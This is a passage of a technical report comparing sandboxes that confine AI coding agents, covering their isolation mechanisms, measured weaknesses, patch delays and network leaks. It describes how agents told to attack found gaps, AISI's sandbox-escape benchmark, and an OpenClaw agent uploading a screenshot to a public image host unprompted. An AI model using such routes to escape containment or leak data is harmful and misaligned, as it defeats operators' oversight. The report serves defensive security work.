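Firecracker's 5 MB overhead is about 4% of the memory used by the smallest Lambda functions (128 MB), well within Amazon's original target of 10%. But each virtual machine also keeps its own copy of files it has read recently, and *TrEnv-X* (2025) found that many microVMs running the same software waste memory on identical copies. gVisor leaves more of this file caching to the host, which uses memory better but can be slower. Agents also take up memory while they sit idle waiting for the model. *TideSand* (2026) measured two agent tasks that used the processor in bursts but occupied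 memory throughout.

gVisor's runtime overhead depends heavily on what the program does. Plain computation runs at full speed, because gVisor doesn't interfere with ordinary processor instructions. System calls pass through the Sentry, which slows down databases and other programs that use files or the network heavily, according to gVisor's *Production guide*. Engineers at Ant, the Chinese payments company, reduced the overhead considerably in a large deployment. After their optimisations, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%, according to a post published by gVisor (2021). Those were established services that the engineers could tune, so the overhead is probably higher for a coding agent that unpacks thousands of small files.

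### Is a container a security boundary?

gVisor's description of the project states flatly that "Containers are not a sandbox", because a single vulnerability can be enough to escape from one. Many security engineers put it as "containers are not a security boundary". The technical point is correct, since a hostile program can call a good deal of the shared kernel directly.

Taken literally, though, the slogan is wrong. The package that searched for cloud keys made an ordinary file request, which a properly configured container would have blocked. Getting past the container would require a working kernel exploit, which is much harder to come by than a line of code that reads a file. The objection also applies equally to Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt, which rely on the host's kernel too. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but considers the comparison with Seatbelt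 unsettled and argues that it depends on the threat model.

A container's strength also depends on which system calls it allows. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so a filter that allows only common system calls can remove much of the risk. Such a filter is more practical for a web server, whose needs are well known, than for a coding agent.

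Virtual machines can fail as well. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a processor-related flaw that affected the Xen hypervisor and didn't depend on any particular system call. It also warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system secure, since much depends on the surrounding devices and supporting code. A stronger kernel boundary also doesn't correct mistakes in what the operator has shared, and AISI found that advanced models could exploit such configuration mistakes.

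Amazon's early design for Lambda used containers to separate one customer's functions from each other and virtual machines to separate customers, so a break-out from a container could harm only the customer whose code was running. By the same logic, a container is enough for an agent on a rented machine that holds nothing except the project, because an escape gains the attacker very little.

Whether a container is enough is less clear on a laptop, because the host holds the credentials and private files that the sandbox is supposed to protect. A container on an up-to-date kernel is a reasonable defence there against an agent's mistakes and against malicious packages that only look for keys. It isn't enough for a service that runs strangers' code or a laboratory that instructs a model to break out.

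Prasakis notes that container tools such as Docker run containers on a Mac inside a Linux virtual machine. A package that exploits the shared kernel takes over that virtual machine first and still has to escape it to reach macOS. However, it would have access to any Mac folders that the virtual machine can open.

The case for containers relies on the attacker not having a kernel exploit, and that assumption is getting weaker as models improve. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite AISI research in which the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. Performance kept rising as the researchers gave the models more computing time. The test didn't involve escaping from containers, but it suggests that operators should expect more skilled attacks from inside a sandbox than when most sandboxed code came from careless or opportunistic humans.

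### Files and permissions inside the boundary

None of these boundaries protects the files and permissions that an operator deliberately places inside them. If the developer mounts the whole home folder, the package can read the cloud keys from a microVM as easily as from a container. gVisor's command for quick tests, `runsc do`, gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire file system by default, though gVisor recommends a stricter setup for security tests. If the developer ran the malicious package with `runsc do`, it could still read the keys, even with two kernels between it and the host.

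Prasakis separates two jobs that people often expect one sandbox to do. One is to protect the host by keeping the agent away from files that nobody has shared with it. The other is to stop the agent from sending the shared files elsewhere, which requires control over the network. The *Performance Guide* gives a similar reason for not always using gVisor. An attacker who takes over a trusted database may not need to break out of the sandbox, because the users' data is already inside it.

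An agent can also use its access in ways nobody planned, even without an attacker. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent OpenClaw, running in a gVisor sandbox, took a screenshot of gVisor's public website. The chat interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with a link. The upload did no harm because the website was already public, but the same steps would have published a confidential document. gVisor didn't block the upload because the agent had permission to use the network.

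Some permissions are less obvious than access to files. Another agent in the demonstration needed to start containers for its own code, which requires access to Docker's control channel. Perot and Chen ran a separate copy of Docker inside a gVisor sandbox and gave the agent access to that copy's channel. With access to the host's Docker channel, the agent could have used a trusted program outside the sandbox to do things the sandbox forbids.

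Damage to shared files is another gap, which some tools partly address. By default, gVisor keeps changes to a container's root file system in a separate layer, but edits in a folder mounted from the host change the real files directly. Sandlock can optionally hold back changes, including those to the project folder, so the developer can discard a bad edit if someone notices it.

Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access, while another has network access but receives only what the first passes along. If hidden instructions take over the second stage, it still can't open the private files. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock doesn't check the data that passes between stages, so a compromised first stage can pass on secrets or misleading text. The developer also has to divide the work sensibly, because the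 kernel will enforce even a bad division.

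## Open-source sandboxes and which parts of the system they enclose

A kernel rule or a microVM can enclose one shell command, every tool an agent uses, the whole agent, or the agent together with the server that runs its model. When an agent repairs auth.ts, for example, the sandbox might cover only `npm test`, or it might also cover the harness that started the command and the plugins the developer has installed. Sandboxes that use the same isolation mechanism can enclose different parts of the system. Anthropic offers two such sandboxes, and one of them leaves the plugins outside.

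| What the sandbox encloses | What stays outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single shell commands and the processes they start | The harness, its file and web tools, and most plugins | Claude Code's built-in sandbox |
| All tool execution | The harness and the model server | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit |
| The whole agent | The model server, which another company usually runs | nono, SideKernel |
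| The agent and the model server | The host, and any website or service the agent may contact | gVisor's 2026 demonstration |

Most agents call a model whose weights are on a remote server. A sandbox on the developer's laptop limits only what the model's output can do on that laptop, and doesn't contain the weights. It also doesn't keep the conversation private. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, warns that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. A developer who can't let a file leave the machine has to run the model locally or keep the file away from the agent.

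### Single commands

Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps each shell command in Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. When the harness runs `npm test`, the test runner and every package it loads run inside the sandbox. They can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each destination against an initially empty allowlist. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced the number of approval requests users saw by 84%.

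The harness stays outside the sandbox, along with its tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages. Hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol) also stay outside. Anthropic notes that a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the harness's Read tool, which follows a separate set of permission rules. A developer who wants to protect a file of cloud keys has to check both sets of rules.

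By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost the entire disk, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. A malicious package in the tests could read the cloud keys, but could send them only to a permitted destination. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation, because without network limits an agent can send out keys, and without file limits it can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

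Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required package is missing, whereas Sandlock won't start on a kernel that can't enforce its full policy. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or an existing rule allows it without a prompt. Users can disable both these reruns and the fallback for missing packages, and a company can enforce this for all its developers. Even then, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient for unattended work because it covers only shell commands.

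### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code had three flaws that caused it to run code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. A sandbox around shell commands would not have stopped this, because the harness ran the code itself.

A project's settings file is included with its source code and can define hooks. In the most direct case, a developer who downloaded a project to review someone's proposed change would have run that person's hook with the developer's full permissions. The model was not involved, so neither its training nor a classifier watching its actions could have helped. The other two cases involved the same ordering mistake.

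Anthropic advises other developers to handle opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine as carefully as they handle requests from the internet. A sandbox around the whole harness would also have limited the hook to the files and destinations the user had allowed.

Project settings still affect the sandbox after the user has agreed. Claude Code now ignores project settings that switch off file isolation, but it accepts a project's list of commands to run outside the sandbox unless an administrator has made sandboxing mandatory.

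The agent could also write bad settings. If a sandboxed command could edit the settings file, it could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code. The built-in sandbox therefore blocks writes to settings files, even inside the project folder. Anthropic's standalone sandbox has a similar rule, but on Linux it lists the protected files only once, at launch. Anthropic tells users to review anything the session created after that.

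### All tool execution

In one arrangement, the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends every tool call into it. AISI built its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit this way. Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for testing models, runs outside the sandbox, keeps the connection to the model there, and passes in the commands the model requests. Three plugins supply the sandbox. One uses Docker Compose for tests with a few containers, one uses Kubernetes to start and stop many containers on demand, and one uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI uses all three and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit.

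As with METR's Hawk, this split can keep the model's API key, the scores and the logs out of the agent's reach. But the harness still has to read the sandbox's output, and AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect's Python code through it. AISI says it is considering defences. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) says ready-made products may be enough for coding agents on a laptop, but argues that tests of hacking ability require a whole system of controls and monitoring in which the sandbox is only one component, preferably a system the laboratory builds itself.

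Platforms such as E2B and Daytona supply sandboxes to programs that need many of them. microsandbox starts microVMs on the user's own machine. Prasakis classes it mainly as a code library that programs use to create sandboxes, with command-line use as an extra.

OpenSandbox offers a common interface to different kinds of sandbox. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes how a coding agent uses it.

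1. The agent, or the program coordinating it, asks the OpenSandbox server for a sandbox.
2. The server has Docker or Kubernetes create one.
3. The agent sends commands and file operations to `execd`, a small program inside the sandbox, which carries them out.
4. The results go back to the agent.
5. The server deletes the sandbox when the job ends or its time runs out.

The requests are the same whichever system creates the sandbox, so a developer can change systems without rewriting the agent. But the developer also can't tell from the agent's code how strong the boundary is. Prasakis lists OpenSandbox's default as a container on the host's kernel, with a microVM as an option, so an operator who needs a separate kernel has to select that option.

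The two halves can also belong to different organisations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option, in public beta, in which tools run on the customer's infrastructure while the agent loop stays on Anthropic's. The customer's sandbox therefore contains neither the harness nor the weights. Anthropic promises that sensitive files stay within the customer's perimeter. The stored files do, but the model can work only with what the tools return, so any passage it reads goes to Anthropic.

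### The whole agent

Anthropic publishes the mechanism behind its command sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime. A user can start Claude Code or another program through it, which puts the harness, its file tools, hooks and MCP servers inside the boundary. By default, the runtime blocks all network access and allows writes only to a few folders of its own, so the user must first grant access to the project and the model's API. Without a settings file, the runtime still starts but blocks nearly everything.

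An early version had the opposite problem and failed to restrict the network when a policy listed no permitted domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. By April 2026 the runtime had reached version 0.0.49 and about 340,000 downloads a month, according to ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*. Anthropic still calls it a research preview and warns that its settings format may change.

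nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac. It runs on Windows only through WSL2, Microsoft's built-in way of running Linux. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that its company, nolabs, was co-founded by Luke Hinds, who also built Sigstore, a widely used system for verifying where software packages come from. Users download a profile for their agent, which sets the files and network destinations it may reach.

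nono can also place individual tools in sandboxes of their own, with rules separate from the agent's. nolabs' *nono* gives the example of an agent that may run `git`, which may in turn run the remote-login tool `ssh`, while the agent can't run `ssh` directly. This is stricter than one boundary around everything, because the agent and its tools don't share every permission. It also means more rules for someone to write and check. The network default deserves a look before use. In an older release that  documents, users had to add a flag to cut off the network, whereas current profiles include an allowlist.

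NVIDIA's OpenShell refuses every outbound connection unless both the destination and the program making the connection match an entry in its policy, the opposite of the default in docs.rs' *nono-rs 0.5.0*. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* includes an entry that lets Claude Code reach Anthropic's API, but a different program in the same sandbox couldn't use that entry. In NemoClaw, which runs on OpenShell, a person can approve or deny an unlisted destination while the agent waits, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. To enforce its file rules, OpenShell applies as much of Landlock as the host's kernel supports, so an older kernel gives weaker protection.

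Strands Box, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, adds rules that depend on what the agent has already done. In *Strands Box*, Zorz (2026) describes an agent inside a Seatbelt sandbox whose shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic all pass through checkpoints with a shared history. A rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer file, or allow it to publish code only after the tests pass. An ordinary sandbox can't express either rule. However, if the user grants the agent direct access to files, that access bypasses the checkpoints and is missing from the history. Marc Brooker of AWS, a co-author of the Firecracker paper, concedes that the design requires trusting more code, including complex interpreters, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy.

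Prasakis built SideKernel to run Claude Code in a microVM on Macs. One command starts a temporary virtual machine with the current folder mounted, and a proxy on the Mac supplies the login so that the credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Prasakis relaxed some defaults for convenience. The agent has network access until the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's API, and any port the agent opens automatically becomes available on the Mac. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Developers can't test native Mac applications in a Linux virtual machine, so some would have to use Seatbelt or work without a sandbox.

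Microsoft has published MXC, a tool that covers Windows as well as Linux and Macs. It is too early to rely on it, because Microsoft warns in the documentation, quoted by Origin, against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary for now.

### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop

Claude Cowork has used two of these arrangements. It originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, which had access to the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command without the sandbox, so neither a hidden instruction nor a tired user could get a command exempted from it.

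When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Now Claude can still answer the user when the virtual machine crashes, and can help find the fault.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network access are available to code the agent runs. This argument is convincing for malicious packages and destructive commands, but less so for flaws in the harness, which now runs on the user's computer. A mistake like the one with project settings would previously have given an attacker control inside the virtual machine, but could now affect the host directly. Cowork also no longer has the guarantee that no outside process can make exceptions, so its safety depends partly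 on how Anthropic has written the outer process.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to reach databases on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer limits what a malicious server can do. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

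### The agent and the model server

Perot and Chen put both agents and models in gVisor sandboxes on one rented machine with eight graphics processors. They ran three open-source agents (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent), each in its own sandbox. Another sandbox held Ollama, an open-source model server, which ran a different open-weight model for each agent. The agents exchanged messages with each other and the user through a chat server, which also ran in a sandbox.

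Hermes Agent had the most elaborate setup, with its code in one sandbox, its browser in another, and its web-crawling service in several more. An attacker who took over the browser would therefore not have gained access to the agent's own files.

Because the models ran locally, the agents' prompts didn't have to go to a model company. The sandbox around Ollama also separated the host from the program that loads the model files. The host, its graphics driver and the Docker service that started the sandboxes were still outside them. The agents could also use the web, which is how OpenClaw uploaded its screenshot.

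The demonstration shows that gVisor can run all these programs. It doesn't test whether the setup would withstand an attack, and Perot and Chen switched off some authentication to keep it simple. They call the setup contrived and recommend something smaller for real use. Simple tools, such as a web fetcher, get their own sandboxes because they don't need local files. The harness also gets one because some agents can rewrite their own code and settings, and a sandbox lets the damage be undone. The credentials and the component that decides what the agent may do stay outside so that the agent can't copy or change them.

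Perot and Chen describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient" for agents. As they say, someone still has to choose the policy. But gVisor isn't strictly necessary, because a microVM could do the same job.

### The tools compared

The table includes Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product, because it was the most popular sandbox in a survey by Prasakis. Docker's *Policies* gives the product's network rule.

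| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Boundary | Default network rule | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | Anthropic | Apache 2.0 | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | All traffic blocked | Research preview |
| nono | nolabs | Apache 2.0 | Landlock or Seatbelt | Allowlist in the agent's profile | Approaching version 1.0 |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Open source | Landlock and a network proxy | Blocked unless destination and program match | Preview in March |
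| Strands Box | AWS | Open source | Seatbelt and policy checkpoints | Blocked unless a rule permits it | Developer preview for Macs with Apple chips |
| SideKernel | Prasakis | Not yet open; Prasakis intends to publish the source | MicroVM | Open until the user blocks it | Prototype for Claude Code on Macs |
| Docker Sandboxes | Docker | Closed source | MicroVM | Web traffic blocked unless a rule allows it | Available free of charge |
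| E2B | E2B | Apache 2.0, but cloud customers can't check which code is running | Firecracker microVM | Depends on configuration | Cloud service or self-hosted |
| Daytona | Daytona | Closed since June | Container or microVM | Depends on configuration | Old public code no longer updated |
| microsandbox | Super Rad Company | Open source | MicroVM | Depends on configuration; can block all traffic or use an allowlist | Runs on the user's machine |
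| OpenSandbox | Agentic AI Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Container by default | Depends on configuration | Joined the foundation by October |
| Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | AISI | Open source | Container or virtual machine | Depends on the isolation level chosen for the test | In use at AISI and other testing organisations |

### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had.

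These figures are rough at best. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real rate to be considerably lower. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The share of respondents who had used a sandbox also depends on whether a coding agent's built-in sandboxing counts. Of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox, seven said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to nearly half. But Claude Code, by far the most common agent in the survey, leaves its command sandbox off by default, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they assumed.

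Prasakis designed SideKernel on the theory that inconvenience keeps people from using sandboxes. The survey supports this only in part. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 complained of having to set everything up from scratch, 8 of networking trouble and 7 of difficulty sharing files. Among the 35 who had never used a sandbox, only 4 said using one looked too difficult, while 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. For that group, a sandbox that comes with the agent and is on by default would probably make more difference than a more convenient one they had to find and install.

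## How strong the sandboxes are when measured, and what open code adds

Developers have little independent evidence about which sandbox to trust. Many of the figures given so far come from the people who built the tools, including Sandlock's ten passed checks. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov published a detailed comparison of five products that run untrusted code. Two smaller comparisons of sandboxes for coding agents followed in the autumn.

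### The five-product study

Each product relies on an engine, the component that provides the isolation. arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, E2B uses Firecracker and microsandbox uses libkrun, so all three run microVMs. gVisor is its own engine. Daytona uses runc, the program Docker uses to create containers.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested each product with its default settings and took six measures.

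- Attack surface is how much kernel code a sandboxed program can bring into play.
- Leakage is what the program can learn about the host.
- Hardening is whether the operator can add further Linux protections, such as a system-call filter.
- Known flaws are the engine's published vulnerabilities over two years.
- Patch delay is how long fixes take to reach the product.
- Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to find bugs. The study counts only fuzzing that outsiders can see.

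The first three measures come mainly from probes of running sandboxes, and the last three from source code, security advisories and public test results.

| Measure | arrakis | E2B | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different host system calls used, light workload | 5 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| Risky kernel functions reachable, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details leaked, in 28 checks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
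| Linux protections the operator can't add, of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Engine flaws published in two years | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Engine version in May 2026 | Unchanged for 471 days | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | Updated every one to three months | Always the latest | Up to date by default |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Written but not run automatically | None | None | Continuous | Narrow |

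The study gives no overall score, because operators have different priorities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to break out of any sandbox. They also left egress controls and credential handling for a second part, so a product could do well on every row and still let an agent send out a secret.

Daytona, the only container product in the study, started every container in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's usual system-call filter and several other protections. Operators couldn't change this without editing the source code. A carefully configured Docker container would probably have done better. The results in Daytona's row are also for its public version, which it stopped updating in June.

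Daytona leaked the most about the host, including the processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers. These details don't let a program escape the sandbox, but a serial number lets it recognise the same machine later, which matters to a laboratory that wants to keep its test systems anonymous.

### What "reachable" means

arrakis comes out best on the first row of the table and worst on the second. While it ran a trivial command, its engine used only 5 different system calls on the host, against 57 for Daytona. Yet a program inside arrakis could reach 12 of the 14 risky kernel functions, against 5 in gVisor.

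Andronchik and Lokhmakov linked each of the 14 functions to a known family of vulnerabilities. A test program inside the sandbox then requested each function. A function counted as reachable if a kernel passed the request to the code that handles it. An attacker would still need an unfixed bug in that code, so a reachable function is only a place where an attack could start.

Most of arrakis's 12 functions are in the guest kernel, where a bug wouldn't by itself endanger the host. Daytona's 11 are more worrying because they are in the host's kernel.

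By default, arrakis lets programs in the guest reach the interface for starting virtual machines of their own. This function is more concerning than the others because supporting it exposes more of the host's virtualisation code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed with harmless requests that the interface worked but didn't start a virtual machine. They planned to notify arrakis's maintainers before publishing.

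Their explanation for E2B's low count, that Firecracker's filter allows only 55 system calls, is less convincing. That filter limits the calls Firecracker can make to the host and has no effect on the calls a program can make to the guest kernel. More likely, the count is low because E2B's standard image gives ordinary programs fewer rights, whereas arrakis and microsandbox run them with administrator rights in the guest.

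gVisor's low count is easier to explain. The Sentry doesn't implement several of the risky functions, so requests for them simply fail. Programs that depend on those functions fail too, which is part of the price of gVisor's design.

A sandbox with a small attack surface can still have security flaws. Firecracker had the tightest system-call limit in the study, but both of its published flaws in the two-year period could help an attacker cross the boundary. One was in a virtual device and the other in the jailer that confines Firecracker.

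### Zero published flaws

libkrun, the engine of microsandbox, had no published vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it first on that basis. Its code may be free of bugs, though this is unlikely for about 72,000 lines. Its developers may have fixed bugs without announcing them, or nobody may have searched very hard.

They consider the last explanation the most likely, because they found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security. They call its risk "unmeasured", which seems right, so a buyer would be wrong to treat the zero as evidence that libkrun is secure.

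The same problem makes the other counts hard to compare. The difference between gVisor's three published flaws and Firecracker's two means very little, since developers who search harder find more. None of gVisor's three allowed an escape to the host. runc's four are more informative, because all of them could help code get out of a container and at least three resembled bugs from earlier years.

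The engine counts also exclude vulnerabilities in the underlying kernel. Linux had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five engines combined. Many of the 3,500 are irrelevant to any given sandbox, but a container exposes its host to far more of them than gVisor or a microVM does.

Fuzzing gives some evidence about bugs that nobody has published yet. gVisor's developers run a fuzzer continuously and post the results on a public dashboard. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written fuzzing programs for 18 components, but their automated checks only confirm that these programs compile. In May 2026 they disclosed a serious flaw in the virtual disk code, which one of the programs covers. Running that program might have found the flaw earlier than the security researcher from Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, who found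 it by reading the code.

No microVM engine in the study had continuous public fuzzing. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker internally, but outsiders can't check that. An operator has to choose between a microVM's separate guest kernel and gVisor's more visible testing.

### How long fixes take to arrive

A fix protects no one until the engine's developers release a new version, the maker of the sandbox product adopts it, and the operator installs the updated product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that nearly all the delay they could measure came after the developers' release.

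For Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and nearly all of runc's flaws, the developers published the vulnerability and the fix on the same day. This is weak evidence of how fast they fix flaws, because under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and everyone involved keeps it secret until the fix is ready.

gVisor's developers release the fix first and announce the vulnerability later. For four recent flaws, the gap was between 165 and 458 days. Operators who always install the newest version had protection long before the public knew of any problem. Those who update only when they see a security notice would have gone without it for months.

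The products built on these engines varied much more in how up to date they were. arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which the engine's developers made 12 releases. The self-hosted edition of E2B had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days. Daytona, which has the weakest boundary of the five, was up to date because its standard installation uses the runc that comes with Docker.

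The version arrakis used was 471 days old, but arrakis had been missing an important fix for less time than that. The newer releases corrected two serious flaws, one of which had been public for about 90 days and the other for a week. E2B had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw. These are still long gaps for services that run hostile code, because anyone could look up both the flaw and the version in use.

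Sometimes a fix never arrives. Operators who ignored Daytona's instructions and installed runc from Ubuntu's main archive would never have received fixes for three flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu's maintainers had decided that adapting the fixes to their older version would be too intrusive.

Old flaws matter especially for AI agents. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can break out of containers. In its early results, every successful breakout used a vulnerability that was already public. Keeping the engine up to date would remove many of these vulnerabilities, whichever engine the operator uses.

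### Tests with an agent told to attack

The five-product study measured engines without involving an AI agent. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, reports a more direct test. TNG, a German company, built a project containing fake secrets and told agents running Claude models to attack their own sandboxes. The company bypassed the harness's approval prompts so that only the sandbox could stop the agents.

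The six kinds of attack were reading a secrets file inside the project, reading files outside it, changing or deleting files outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running destructive commands. The four tools were Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two that the company developed itself. None of them blocked every attack.

Claude Code's sandbox reliably prevented changes outside the project, but the agent could read the secrets and send them to an outside server. The read access matches Anthropic's documentation, but the network access doesn't, since sandboxed commands are supposed to start with an empty allowlist. The bypassed prompts may have contributed to the network access, but the company published only a short summary without the exact settings.

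nono could not protect a single file inside a permitted folder on Linux. This follows from the way Landlock works, because its rules grant access to a folder and everything in it, without exceptions. Restricting the network with nono also took careful configuration.

The two in-house tools did better. One, OMAC, wraps the whole harness in Seatbelt or Landlock and prompts the user about new files and destinations. It blocked the agent from the secrets file and everything outside the project. In the other, a container with a network proxy, the agent erased the container's own files but did not harm the host.

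TNG Technology Consulting had a stake in this outcome. It also chose the attacks, and a company tends to test for the problems it designed its products to solve. Whether the erased container counts as a failure depends on the threat model. If the container held only a copy of the project, the sandbox worked as intended. According to the summary, no tool blocked everything, but no specific failure is listed for OMAC.

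The test shows that capable models will find gaps in default settings when told to. It can't show how often an agent would do so unprompted, or how well the tools would withstand an attack on the kernel. The company sensibly recommends any of the four over no sandbox, because even an imperfect one limits the damage from an agent's mistakes.

In November, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski Security, compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. Of these, only nono also appears in the September test and only microsandbox in the five-product study, which is too little overlap to combine the three comparisons into a ranking. A shared set of tests that every maker ran on each release would be more useful than a fourth comparison of a different set of products.

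### Does open code make a sandbox safer?

The first advantage of open code is that outsiders can inspect it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could see Daytona's privileged mode and arrakis's old engine because both projects had published their source. Outsiders, including the researcher from Qubes OS, have also found flaws in the engines. Academics at Hebrew University and Bar-Ilan University discovered that gVisor's network code used weak random numbers, which leaked information about the host.

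Open code also lets people share the work of fixing flaws. Engineers at Meta wrote the fix for the virtual disk flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, and every product built on that engine could then use it. Popular components benefit too, because many organisations run them and attackers have been testing them for years.

All of these benefits depend on somebody doing the work, and the right to inspect code doesn't mean that anyone qualified has inspected it. A July 2026 copy of the project page for nono carried a warning that the tool was "not yet security audited for production use". The same is probably true of many new sandboxes that don't carry such a warning.

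A serious flaw can go unnoticed for years, even in heavily used code. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, describes a Linux kernel flaw that the security company Theori disclosed in April. It could give an ordinary program full control of nearly any Linux system shipped since 2017. The flaw remained for about nine years even though Linux is among the most closely examined open-source projects. Srnka, who is E2B's head of engineering, says its sandboxes were unaffected. The five-product study supports the general point, because such a flaw affects containers directly but reaches a microVM only through its guest kernel.

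Attackers can read open code too. Daytona gave this as its reason for closing its source, and AI models make the concern more serious because they can search large amounts of code for little money. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite KernelGPT, a project in which researchers used GPT-4 to describe kernel functions for a fuzzer. The project found 24 previously unknown bugs in Linux. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and current models are much better at this kind of work.

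But defenders can use the same models on the same code before each release. Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who examines the code first and how quickly fixes spread. Openness is probably a net benefit for a project with active maintainers and prompt updates. It is riskier for a product that stays on an old engine, because attackers can learn from each public fix which flaws the old version still has.

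Closing the source would do little to protect such a product, because attackers could still study the open engine inside it. Customers could also no longer check how old that engine was. Similarly, Daytona's customers and other outsiders can't inspect its newer versions to see whether they still use privileged mode.

Open code doesn't prevent bad settings either, because each operator's configuration is usually private and reviewers of the source code never see it.

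### The weakness of custom parts

Anthropic's experience suggests that age and wide use matter more than whether the code is open. The company's own network proxy failed by letting data out through a permitted destination. The virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp held up, though not all of these are open source. For example, Apple and Microsoft supply the virtualisation software that Claude Cowork uses.

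Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before AI agents became common, but the proxy was new and only Anthropic used it. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, the company therefore focused its review on the newer parts around gVisor.

This is one company's account of a few incidents, but other incidents are consistent with it. The early network flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime was in Anthropic's own code, not in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on sandboxes undermined by programs on the host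 that read the agent's output.

A flaw in a shared component can expose thousands of operators on the same day, as the Linux flaw did, but many people then work on the fix and news of it spreads quickly. A flaw in a custom proxy affects fewer people and may go unnoticed for longer.

Most agent sandboxes combine old and new parts. nono, for example, is new, but it enforces its rules with Landlock, which is part of Linux. Someone assessing such a tool can reasonably spend little time on the kernel mechanism and most on the code that writes the rules, filters network traffic and hands over credentials. A buyer can't judge that code from a product page's mention of Firecracker or gVisor.

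## Network access, credentials and leaks through permitted channels

A sandbox can enforce its policy exactly and still leak a file, so the egress rules have to be written to prevent leaks. Suppose `npm test` runs in a flawless microVM, and the developer allows connections to the public package registry so the tests can download dependencies. A malicious package can read auth.ts, because the tests need that file, and send its contents to the registry, which accepts uploads from anyone who publishes packages.

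### From no network to inspected requests

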